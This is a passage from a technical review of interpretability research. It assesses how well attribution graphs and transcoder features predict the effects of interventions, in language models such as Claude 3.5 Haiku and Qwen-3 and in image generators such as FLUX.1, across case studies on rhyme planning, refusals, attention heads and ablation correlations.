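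Next they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the network output "Sacramento". Substituting features for other places also worked, but places that aren't US states needed stronger injections, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into the circuit. The substitution alone would be inconclusive, since California features might promote "Sacramento" by a route that the network doesn't use for Texas and Austin, but the suppression results make that less likely.

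In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of substitution with pictures. They trained a transcoder for every MLP in the language part of Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model that accepts images. Then they gave the model the words "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars or Earth, and traced a graph for each picture. In the Mars run, they suppressed the mid-layer visual features for Mars and activated those they had found for Earth. The later features and the final output changed to concepts related to Earth.

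They judged this one worked example by inspection. They state that they performed all their experiments on the "transcoder-replaced model". If this means the transcoders ran in place of the original MLPs, the experiments did not test the original network. Their update rule, which adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the residual stream, would work in either network. Their most striking finding, an explanation of why the network counts five fingers on a six-fingered hand, is based on reading the graph.

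### Releasing a refusal

The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku allow a different sort of test, because the claim is that one group of features suppresses another. In the graph, "can't answer" features are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for known entities and known answers suppress them. The network therefore apologises when a user asks which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, but answers when the user asks about Michael Jordan.

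If this is right, activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question should make the network invent an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues did this, the network named a seemingly random sport, or sometimes chess. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan question had a less clear effect. The network sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which suggest uncertainty. Activating the "unknown names" features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal, though the researchers had expected one.

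That last result is compatible with the main claim, since the features for Jordan were presumably still active and suppressing the refusal, and may have outweighed the unknown-name features. But it shows that the graph poorly represented the relative strength of the two sets of features. Lindsey and colleagues add that interesting effects generally required intervention strengths far above the features' natural activations, and that they had probably captured only part of the mechanism.

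The researchers then used the circuit to explain an error that the network makes without intervention. When a user asks for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the network names a famous one that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active on this question, as if recognising the name were enough to permit an answer. Suppressing them substantially raised the "can't answer" features and eventually produced a refusal. This is a useful check because the researchers had identified the features on a different question, the Jordan one.

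### Planning a rhyme

The rhyme case has attracted the most follow-up work. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline between the two lines, before the model began writing the second line. In the graph, features for the sound of "grab it" activate these candidate features, which promote "rabbit" at the end of the next line.

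*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tests whether a model plans its rhymes, using a poem whose second line ends in "rabbit". The experiment suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at each token position in turn. This had an effect only at the newline before the second line. The "rabbit" features are active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere would have removed nothing, but the injected "green" feature could have worked at other positions and did not. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words in the middle of the line to ones that suited "habit". This supports the stronger claim that the network not only chooses the rhyme in advance but also writes towards it.

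In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. One printed sample for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself. The 70% figure measures how well an injected feature can control a line, not how often the network plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

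Hanna and Ameisen set out to make the term "planning" more exact. They require an internal representation that meets two conditions:

1. It causes the network to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later (forward planning).
2. It also causes the network to write a context in which that word fits (backward planning).

Suppose a network has a feature for "Austin" that is active at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", and ablating the feature stops the network from answering "Austin". This meets the first condition but probably not the second, because "is" would follow "Texas" even without the feature.

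Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task tests the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the network should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models they traced, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, correctly produced "an" more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always wrote "a". Hanna and Ameisen used a rule to find features for the planned word, then set them to 0 where a network had succeeded and multiplied them by 5 where it had failed. Setting them to 0 reduced the probability of a correct "an", and multiplying them by 5 greatly increased it, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither intervention had much effect when the correct article was "a", which is probably the networks' default.

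This case includes two checks that the earlier cases lack. In the first, ablating randomly chosen features occasionally hurt performance, but amplifying random features never produced the improvement. In the second, the interventions were repeated with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects on the output remained. The effects became much weaker, and amplification hurt performance as often as it helped. The "accountant" features therefore can't work simply by promoting "an" directly. They seem to act through intermediate features that promote an article.

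The results for couplets were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and injected those of another couplet at 7 times their original activation. They found these factors by manual search. After this intervention, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen compared this with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%, but the comparison is lenient because they steered only couplets that the network had already rhymed. Still, the features clearly influence a word several tokens away, so the first condition holds.

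To test whether the network builds a line around the rhyme it has chosen, researchers took the original line and the lines written while steering towards a new rhyme, and removed the last word from each. They then had the network finish the lines while steering towards the new rhyme. If the network had prepared the steered lines for their new ending, those lines should have made the new rhyme easier to reach, but they made almost no difference. In the Qwen models, at least, choosing a rhyme early doesn't seem to involve building the line around it.

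In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) ran into a different problem when trying to reproduce the newline result in two smaller networks, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using public CLTs. In one example, the network had to finish a line that should rhyme with "about". Jacopin suppressed the features for "-out" words and injected one for "around" at each position. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million everywhere except the final token of the prompt, where it rose to 46%. In Gemma, the probability peaked at that position in 95 of the 136 combinations of prompt and substitute rhyme.

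The spike looks like the one in Claude but occurs at a different position, the final token of the prompt. The network is about to write the rhyming word at that point, so a feature that promotes "around" can have its effect without any planning. Jacopin first called this position the planning site but corrected the claim in July 2026, after further experiments showed that the same intervention at the newline does nothing in these networks. The finding that position matters does carry over from Claude. The result agrees with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning is weaker in small models.

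Researchers at Anthropic later tested the newline claim without a transcoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the technique that Šekrst and Geld criticise, which translates an activation into English and back. The researchers applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 at the newline after "grab it", and the resulting description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the network at the newline along the difference between the two activations.

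When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded roughly half the time. Some completions were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, may extend over several tokens, or may be lost in the translation into English and back.

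The steering direction doesn't come from a transcoder, so this experiment is more independent evidence that something at the newline affects the end of the next line. It is weaker evidence that the model is planning the line. Šekrst and Geld argue that in a related experiment from the same paper, the difference vector may just carry the content of the edit, so the network responds as it would to a prompt containing that content. Their objection applies here too, since the edit changed the carrots as well as the rhyme. The experiment also used a newer network than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it can't confirm the original circuit in detail.

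### Reopening the frozen attention patterns

Several of the 2025 graphs left out the most interesting step because they treated attention patterns as fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to these cases with a method for explaining why a head attends where it does. A head computes a score for each pair of positions. Leaving out bias and error terms, they write the score as a sum over pairs of features:

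$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j$$

Here $x_q$ is the residual stream at the query position (the one that attends), $x_k$ is the residual stream at the key position (the one it may attend to), and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head. The features $i$ and $j$ come from SAEs on the residual stream, with activations $a$ and decoder directions $d$. When a term is large, its two features together draw the head's attention. Researchers can then change one of these features only in the input to the attention score and let the rest of the network respond.

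In the "Aunt Sally" example, the attention score depended partly on features at "Sally" that mark the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the key side of the relevant heads, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. Freezing attention can therefore make a circuit look more decisive than it is when the network runs normally.

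Two earlier conjectures held up fairly well. One was that certain heads turn a concept into its opposite when a French prompt asks for the opposite of "petit". Suppressing the features for "opposite" on the query side made the network predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible". The other conjecture concerned a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. Kamath and colleagues moved "correct answer" features from option B to the other options, and report that the effects on the network's answer support the proposed mechanism. They couldn't explain how the network identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

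In a new case, the network answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of attention heads responds when the colour and the object match, and another responds when they don't. Kamath and colleagues had expected the network to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side shifted attention between the two sets of heads and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No", even at moderate intervention strengths.

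In this case, a researcher's guess didn't match the graph, and an intervention then supported the account that replaced it. The published case studies contain few clear examples of a different kind of failure, in which the original network doesn't behave as the graph predicts. The closest is probably the Jordan question, where the predicted refusal didn't appear.

### Selection of cases and layers

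The table below sets out the main cases. The last column gives whatever the researchers compared the effect with, apart from the unmodified run.

| Case | Claim tested | Strength | Outcome | Prompts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues | Words promote their initials, which combine | −1, and −5 for "say _A" | Mostly as predicted; two groups weak at −1 | 1 | Other supernodes |
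| Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues | "Sport" and "Jordan" pathways are separate | Suppression | As predicted | 1 | The other pathway |
| 36+59, Ameisen and colleagues | Last digit and rough size are separate | −1 | Pathways as predicted; answers 98 and 91 | 1 | The other pathway |
| Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues | Answer depends on a "Texas" step | Negative multiples, plus injection | "Sacramento" after the California swap | 1, with several swaps | The other pathway |
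| Known entities, Lindsey and colleagues | Known-answer features hold back refusal | High | Mostly as predicted; one expected refusal missing | A few | None |
| "Rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues | Rhyme chosen at the newline | Suppression plus injection | Injected word ends 70% of lines | 1 in detail, 25 for injection | Other token positions |
| "a" or "an", Hanna and Ameisen | Planned noun determines the article | 0 and 5 | As predicted for "an", little effect for "a" | A dataset | Random features |
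| Couplets, Hanna and Ameisen | Early rhyme features shape the line | −3 and 7 | New rhyme about 40%; line not adapted | Drawn from 985 first lines | Original line as context |
| Final-token rhyme, Jacopin | Rhyme control sits at one position | Suppression plus injection | Peak at final token in 95 of 136 pairs | 4 in Gemma | Other token positions |
| "Mouse", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Newline holds a plan for the rhyme | Varied | Success about half the time | 1 | None |
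| Banana, Kamath and colleagues | Matching heads decide the answer | Moderate | "Yes" becomes "No" | 1 | None |
| Mars, Yang and colleagues | Visual features determine the planet | Suppression plus activation | Output turns to Earth | 1 | None |

These results show that researchers can often name a group of features, change it, and get roughly the change in output they predicted. The Dallas and *Polymer* substitutions would be hard to explain if the groups had nothing to do with states or last digits. But the rows can't be combined into a success rate. They count different things, and most of the experiments were run because someone had found an interesting graph.

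Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure measures how often a graph was illuminating, not how often interventions on the original network confirmed it. They describe the published examples as success cases and a biased sample, and offer them as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least one context.

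The researchers settled the feature labels and supernodes before measuring any effects, so they couldn't redraw the groups to fit the results. They also tried to choose the cases before running the validation experiments, which makes it less likely that they picked cases because they passed. They don't report how many interventions failed and were left out of the diagrams.

The choice of layers also biases the results in the graph's favor. For each supernode in the acronym case, Ameisen and colleagues reported results for the end layer that most suppressed the answer's logit. The effects on other supernodes weren't selected for size in the same way, but some of them are direct effects that were certain to match the graph. A diagram can therefore show these effects beside ones that might not have matched, without marking which are which. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight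 to the network's actual output.

Intervening on whole supernodes makes the test even coarser. If reversing six features together makes the answer less likely, two of them may have caused the whole effect, or one may have had the opposite effect. The prediction is usually only that a value will go up or down, which is fairly easy to get right when the researcher can also choose the intervention's strength and layer.

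Ameisen and colleagues accept most of this. They reply that they use graphs mainly to generate hypotheses about specific mechanisms, which experiments must then test. In the cases they published, features typically had the effects they expected, but they note that the graphs make much finer predictions than such coarse experiments can check. They therefore also measured correlations between predicted and actual effects across all the features in a sample of prompts. Ideally, they want to predict accurately how changing any feature, at any layer, will affect any other.

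## Predicted and measured effects across many interventions

A case study checks only a few of the effects a graph implies. A broader test intervenes on every feature, interesting or not, and compares the predicted effects with the measured ones.

Shi and colleagues point out that the formula for the weight between two transcoder features gives no bound on how much the transcoder's approximation errors can distort a graph's edges, so researchers have to measure the distortion.

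### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature, one at a time, on 20 prompts and measured how much the original network's output changed. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They then compared three predictors of the size of the change: the feature's activation, the weight of its direct edge to the answer, and its influence on the answer over all paths. Influence predicted best, followed by direct edge weight and then activation.

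This ranking is evidence for the indirect paths in the graphs. An intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, so good predictions from direct edges alone would be weak evidence about the original MLPs. Influence also includes paths that pass through other features. If those paths were artifacts of the transcoders, including them should not have improved the predictions.

In a second test, Ameisen and colleagues again ablated each feature and recorded how much the activation of every later feature changed, as a fraction of its original value. They compared these changes with the ablated feature's influence on each later feature. The Spearman correlation, averaged over the 20 prompts, was 0.72. This statistic compares only the order of two lists. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the three graphs they plotted,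 few pairs had a large influence and no measured effect, or a small influence and a large effect. They had wanted to check whether inactive features would switch on and cancel the perturbation, and these plots suggest that this wasn't common.

Several details make the 0.72 less impressive. The experiment used constrained patching from the ablated feature's own layer to two layers later, a range that Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary. Later features that read from the stream inside that range mostly receive the direct effect, so part of the agreement was close to guaranteed. The comparison also ignored signs, because influence is unsigned. If the graph showed one feature promoting another but the ablation showed the first suppressing the second, the pair could still count as a success. There is also no simpler predictor to compare with the 0.72. Features in nearby layers probably affect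 each other more than features far apart, so the number of layers between two features might alone predict the order fairly well.

### Pushing both models in the same direction

In a third experiment, Ameisen and colleagues compared the local replacement model and the original network more completely. They applied the same perturbation to both at a single token position and let each compute the later layers. They froze attention patterns in both models and allowed inactive features in the local replacement model to become active.

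They used three kinds of perturbation:

- **Encoder directions.** They added a feature's encoder direction to the residual stream. The replacement model is most sensitive to these directions.
- **Random directions.** They added a random vector to the residual stream. Such a vector may point mostly along dimensions that the network hardly uses.
- **Upstream features.** They changed the activation of an earlier feature. They consider this the closest of the three to changes that occur when the network processes ordinary text.

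At each later layer, the researchers subtracted each model's unperturbed activations from its perturbed ones, which gave one vector of changes for the local replacement model and one for the original. They compared the vectors' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also calculated a normalized squared error, which depends on both direction and size.

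One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. These two figures fit together. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity and $r$ the size of the change in the replacement model divided by the size of the change in the original. If the squared error is taken relative to the squared size of the original's change, it equals

$$E = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, the error is exactly 0.4. A replacement model that predicted changes of the right size but in a somewhat wrong direction would therefore produce both numbers, as would one whose changes were equally wrong in direction and 60% of the right size. A model that predicted no change would have an error of 1.

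Predicted and measured effects are easiest to match one layer after the intervention. Some of this agreement may be automatic, since the residual stream carries the perturbation forward in both the original and replacement models. For small enough perturbations, the rest depends on whether the transcoder's derivatives match those of the MLP.

The two models diverge further with every layer. The direction of the replacement model's change becomes less accurate gradually, but Ameisen and colleagues describe the effect on its size as potentially "catastrophic". The error can therefore be very large even when the direction is reasonably accurate. If $c$ is still 0.8 but the replacement model's change is three times too large, the error is 1 + 9 − 4.8 = 5.2, which is far worse than predicting no change.

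They suspect the frozen normalization is responsible. When a perturbation makes the residual stream larger in the original network, normalization shrinks the input to the next component. The local replacement model still divides by the old number, so the enlarged stream passes through without the extra shrinking, and this can recur at each layer.

CLTs with larger dictionaries predicted the direction of the changes about as accurately as smaller ones, with signs that the largest were slightly worse, and errors in the predicted magnitude grew with dictionary size. Yet larger dictionaries reconstruct the MLPs' outputs more accurately on ordinary text, so a team that chose its CLT by reconstruction error could end up with one that predicts the effects of interventions no better, or a little worse.

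CLTs were not clearly better than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) either. The two types predicted direction about equally well. To compare errors in size, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in layer 5 and scaled each perturbation so that layer 6 always changed by the same proportion. One layer after the intervention, the PLTs had the lower error. Over several layers, errors accumulated slightly faster in the largest PLT model, possibly because a CLT's features can skip layers, which leaves fewer steps for errors to build up. CLTs produce shorter, more complete graphs that are easier to read, but this experiment gives little reason to think that CLTs are much more faithful.

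Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their successful case studies. This is probably partly because a case study needs only a rough prediction, since the original network computes the actual response. Here the replacement model has to compute every later activation by itself, and each mistake feeds into the next layer.

### What a rank correlation can hide

Influence and effect can have a correlation of 0.72 even when predictions many layers away are this poor, as an invented example with six pairs of features shows.

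| Pair | Layers apart | Influence | Measured change in the later feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 90% |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 30% |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 10% |
| D | 8 | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| E | 9 | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| F | 10 | 0.01 | 2% |

The graph ranks the three nearby pairs correctly and the three distant pairs in reverse order. The Spearman correlation is still 0.77 because the graph correctly ranks every nearby pair above every distant one. The graph also gets relative sizes wrong. Pair A has a third more influence than pair B in the graph but three times the measured effect. Because the correlation uses only ranks, it would be the same if A's effect were thirty times as large as B's.

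Influence does not predict the size of an ablation's effect. Suppose a feature receives an input of 3 from one source and −2 from another, so that its activation is 1. Influence is calculated from absolute values, which gives the sources shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Ablating the first source leaves an input of −2, so the feature switches off and its activation falls by 100%. Ablating the second leaves an input of 3, so the activation rises by 200%, which is twice as large a change even though the second source has less influence.

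The correlation therefore supports using a graph to decide which features to test first, but not to predict how much a later feature will change. Li's experiments with SAEs did measure the size of the prediction errors, which were large whenever the graph ignored features switching on and off.

### The same test in an image generator

The fullest test outside language is in *DifFRACT*, which studies FLUX.1[schnell], a network that turns a text prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in four steps. A number called the seed sets the starting noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture for each seed. The network's first 19 blocks (roughly, layers) keep the text and the image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. The next 38 blocks process both together. The researchers trained a transcoder for each of the 32 MLPs in the first 16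 blocks.

Researchers checked 86 attribution graphs, each explaining a single feature at one position and one denoising step. From each graph they took the 30 features with the most influence on the others. They ablated each of these features at one position in the original network and measured the change in the pre-activation values of the other 29, which gives 870 ordered pairs per graph. They dropped pairs whose predicted and measured effects were both zero, because these would have inflated the agreement. For example, a late feature can't affect an earlier one, so both effects are zero however accurate the graph is.

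| Correlation between influence and measured effect | Mean | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image features, Spearman | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Image features, Pearson | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Text features, Spearman | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Text features, Pearson | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

A few very strong pairs can dominate the Pearson correlation because it uses the values themselves rather than their ranks. The graphs identify these pairs well. Among weaker pairs, two with about the same predicted influence can have measured effects that differ by a factor of ten or more. The Spearman correlation is lower, especially for text features, because it gives these weaker pairs the same weight as the strong ones.

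*DifFRACT* describes its figure for image features as comparable to the 0.72 reported by Ameisen and colleagues, but the two tests are only loosely alike. *DifFRACT* uses per-layer transcoders, includes only the most influential features, and lets the rest of the original network respond freely. Each of these differences could change the result. The 86 graphs come from the case studies, so they are not a random sample, although nobody selected the individual pairs within them.

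The spread within each row matters as much as the average. The same method on the same network produced graphs of very different quality, one with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and another with 0.35. Someone who traces a new graph can't tell its quality from the average.

A graph's completeness does not reliably indicate how well it predicts ablations. The graphs for image features predict ablations better than the graphs for text features, even though they are less complete. Other features account for 84% of the target's value, apart from a constant, in the text graphs but only 46% in the image graphs, where error nodes account for another 30%. Using more computation on each graph helped a little. On 30 targets, tripling the number of features whose inputs the researchers traced raised the Spearman correlation from 0.66 to 0.69 and doubled the size of the pruned graphs.

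Results from two other image generators, FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium, also show that a replacement model can imitate a network more closely without its graphs predicting interventions any better. When the researchers replaced all 32 MLPs with their transcoders and ran the model, the result matched the original best in SD3.5-medium, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for FLUX.1[dev] and 0.78 for FLUX.1[schnell]. The median Spearman correlations were in the opposite order, at 0.57 for SD3.5-medium, 0.64 for FLUX.1[dev] and 0.69 for FLUX.1[schnell]. The three sets of graphs explain different features, so the exact ranking may not mean much.

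### From graphs to pictures

*DifFRACT* also tests whether graphs help researchers change the finished picture. Annotators labelled 4,099 items across ten experiments. For each item, an annotator saw the prompt, a picture made without an intervention, and a picture made from the same seed with one, then answered a multiple-choice question without knowing which intervention had been used. Five experiments had three annotators, who agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.71 to 0.80. The other five had one annotator. A model that can read images then labelled every item again. Its labels favoured the same condition as the annotators' labels in every comparison, but some of the percentages changed considerably.

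The researchers looked at about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph when it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the intervention later worked. This makes the results more representative than if they had kept only successes, and several of the ten experiments failed.

The interventions were strong, with steering factors from −80 to 100, whereas Ameisen and colleagues mostly used −1. The researchers usually intervened at every position and every denoising step, and a named feature often stood for a small group of features. During an intervention, the transcoder replaced the MLP that contained the feature, while the rest of the original network ran as usual.

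#### When text matters

In the graphs, text sources carry on average 90% of the attribution in the first of the four denoising steps and 5% in the last. Suppressing text features for "cat" should therefore work in the early steps but not in the late ones. With a steering factor of −30, suppression in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of pictures, while suppression in the last two removed it from none of 36. The late intervention is a good control because it uses the same features at the same strength. Earlier research had already found that these generators rely on the text mainly at the start, so the graphs correctly recovered a known pattern.

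#### Reflections

The researchers found an image feature in layer 12 that responds to reflections in water and mirrors. In its graph, the main source is a similar feature in layer 11, which contributes about ten times as much as any other. They guessed that the layer-11 feature represents the reflection more narrowly, while the layer-12 feature also carries information about the surrounding surface.

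If so, suppressing the layer-11 feature should remove the reflection and do less damage to the water. At a factor of −30, suppressing either the layer-11 or the layer-12 feature removed or weakened the reflection in about half of 85 pictures. The water's surface stayed intact in 38 of those 44 pictures for layer 11 and in 18 of those 48 for layer 12. As a control, the researchers suppressed two other layer-11 features whose contributions in the graph were about 1% of the main feature's, and all 85 pictures stayed the same.

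The control shows that replacing the layer-11 MLP with a transcoder doesn't alter the picture by itself. It is weaker evidence that the graph picked the right feature, because the control features may have been barely active, and then even −30 times their activation would be a small change. The main result also depends on who judges the pictures. The experiment's only annotator found a removed or weakened reflection in 44 of the 85 layer-11 pictures, while the image-reading model found one in only 16. The model still labeled the surface intact more often for layer 11 than for layer 12.

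#### Concepts, contexts and suppressors

One graph separates two groups of text features that contribute to a picture of a baseball bat. The concept features respond to the words "baseball bat", and the context features respond to related words such as "glove" and "batter". Suppressing the context features left an object with the bat's shape but not its identity in 88% of pictures, compared with 27% for the concept features. Suppressing the concept features replaced or removed the object in 46%, compared with 6% for the context features. The graph was useful here because a search for features active on the words "baseball bat" would have missed the context group. The 88% figure comes from the annotators. The image-reading model's figure was 38%, with the model often reporting a clear bat where the annotators saw a stick.

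Context features can also change the meaning of an ambiguous word. Given "a bat", the network draws the animal. Amplifying the baseball context features by 30 produced a baseball scene or object in 33% of pictures, and amplifying them by 100 produced one in 70%.

Another experiment tests a negative edge. The graph for an image feature that represents cats contains a text feature that responds to "dog" and appears to suppress cat features. Inverting this text feature on prompts about dogs produced no cats in 36 pictures. The researchers had expected this, because other features still promote a dog. Suppressing the dog features alone, at −60, removed the dog in 29 of 36 pictures but produced only one cat. Combining the two interventions turned the dog into a cat in 36% of pictures.

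This fits the graph, and correct predictions of no effect are too rare in this literature. But the combined intervention also used a weaker factor of −20 on the dog features, and perhaps −60 damages the picture too much for a cat to appear. Suppressing the dog features alone at −20 would have shown how much the suppressor contributed.

#### Correcting a colour

Image generators asked for a white stop sign often draw a red one. In the graph for an image feature that represents red, text features that associate the object with red outweigh those for the requested colour. Suppressing the red feature and three of these text features together fixed the colour on 26 to 30 of 30 seeds for each of three prompts. Suppressing the red feature alone fixed it on only a minority of seeds.

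Four features might do better than one no matter how they are chosen, so *DifFRACT* compared several ways of choosing the three companion features. All the comparisons used eight prompts, 30 seeds per prompt, and a factor of −80.

| How the three companions were chosen | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention at all | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| No companions, red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
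| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph beat co-activation, the simple rule in the row above it, by 5.4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The graph also had an advantage because three of the eight prompts were the ones on which its features had already succeeded. Its features destroyed the object less often, but according to the image-reading model that gap was 2.5 points rather than 7.9, which is not significant either.

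With the graph's features, about 33 of the 240 pictures lost their object, and 30 of those were of the blue strawberry, which failed on every seed. The researchers suggest that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so suppressing its association with red also removes the strawberry.

The advantage was larger in the other two generators, where the researchers chose new features by the same rules and relied on the image-reading model for labels. Among pictures that were red without intervention, the graph's features produced the requested colour in 82% of cases in FLUX.1[dev], compared with 63% for co-activation. In SD3.5-medium, the figures were 66% and 41%. The graph's features also destroyed fewer objects in both generators, though they destroyed a third in SD3.5-medium. Overall, the results favour the graph, but a method that needs no graph did nearly as well on the network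 the researchers studied most closely.

#### Moving an object

For prompts that place a red object on the left and a blue one on the right, the researchers found text features for "left" and "right". Which one appears in the graph for red depends on where the prompt puts the red object. Amplifying "right" by 10 and setting "left" to −10 times its activation put the red object in the right half of 85% of pictures. The change to "left" alone did so in 39%. The opposite pair of changes should have no effect, because the red object is already on the left, and the composition stayed the same in 97.5% of pictures.

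This is the only experiment in which the researchers varied the strength over a wide range:

| Factors for "right" and "left" | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | Composition unchanged in 98.8% of pictures |
| 10 and −10 | Red object on the right in 85% |
| 30 and −30 | Picture degraded beyond recognition in 59 of 80 |
| 100 and −100 | Picture degraded beyond recognition in 74 of 80 |

The same features look irrelevant at strength 3, well understood at 10 and merely destructive at 30, so the researchers could have reached any of these conclusions if they had tried only one strength. Most of the other experiments used one or two strengths, so a weak result in one of them may partly reflect an unlucky choice of strength.

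#### Where the interventions failed

Negation produced the clearest failure. Given "a room without a cat", the network usually draws a cat anyway. The researchers found text features that respond to "empty", "without" and similar words, and amplified them by 30. The cat was absent from 10 of 80 pictures (12.5%), compared with 7 (8.75%) without any intervention. Suppressing the features for "cat" removed it from all 80, so intervening on text features can change the picture.

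The researchers conclude that the network correctly represents the cat's absence in its text stream but fails to pass this information to the image stream. However, the features might represent emptiness in general rather than the absence of this particular cat.

Numbers gave a more interesting failure. On prompts that asked for five objects, the network drew 5.31 on average. The researchers amplified the text features for different numerals by 30:

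| Numeral amplified | Average number of objects |
|---|---|
| None | 5.31 |
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

Amplifying the feature for a larger numeral always produces more objects, but never the number the numeral names. Amplifying "five" moves the average away from five, and amplifying "four" slightly raises the average when it should lower it. A test that checked only whether "seven" produces more objects than "three" would have confirmed the features' labels. The features seem to carry information about relative rather than exact quantities. There was a hint of this in the graph, where a prompt for five apples also activates features for several neighbouring numbers.

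An experiment on colour leakage, in which a colour spreads to the wrong object, succeeded only in part. In the graph for blue on the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the researchers found weak contributions from red text features. Amplifying these features by a factor of 30 on similar prompts turned the blue object red in 25% of pictures, but it turned the surroundings red in 62.5%. Raising the factor to 100 didn't help. The researchers consider the direction of cause and effect clear. That seems generous, because the surroundings turned red more than twice as often as the object did, and they had predicted only the change in the object.

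Outside the ten experiments, the researchers also tried to give a bicycle square wheels by suppressing features for roundness and amplifying features for angular shapes. The best result was a square outline drawn around wheels that stayed round.

These failures don't necessarily mean that the graphs were wrong. A graph in *DifFRACT* explains one feature in the first 16 blocks, and that feature's effect on the picture also depends on 41 later blocks that the graph doesn't cover. For the same reason, a successful change to the picture doesn't confirm the path in the graph. The pictures show how useful a graph is for choosing interventions, but ablating individual pairs tests more directly whether the graph describes the network.

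### Related measurements

Other quantitative work mostly addresses a different question. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Marks and colleagues (2025), who built circuits from SAE features in the small language model Pythia-70M and tested how much of the network's behaviour each circuit could sustain when they replaced everything outside it with average values. On subject–verb agreement tasks, circuits of roughly 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour. The smaller circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted scored only 0.21 on their measure of faithfulness. Removing the error terms from the residual stream also severely disrupted the network. These experiments test whether a circuit is sufficient, but a sufficient circuit could still poorly predict what happens when one of its features changes.

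New replacement models often appear without either kind of test. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source library for training CLTs. They used it to train one for the billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight GPUs. They judge their CLTs by the share of the MLPs' output they explain (70–80%), a replacement score (about 0.8) and a similar measure of graph completeness (about 0.95). All three are measured on the unperturbed network, and the results from the 18-layer language model and the image generators suggest that high scores of this kind are weak evidence of how well a graph will predict an intervention. Draye and colleagues also note that few studies have applied CLTs. Their library can already run interventions through circuit-tracer, so its users could ablate every feature in a sample of graphs and publish the correlation between predicted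 and measured effects alongside the other scores.

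## Networks with a known mechanism, and replacement models that disagree

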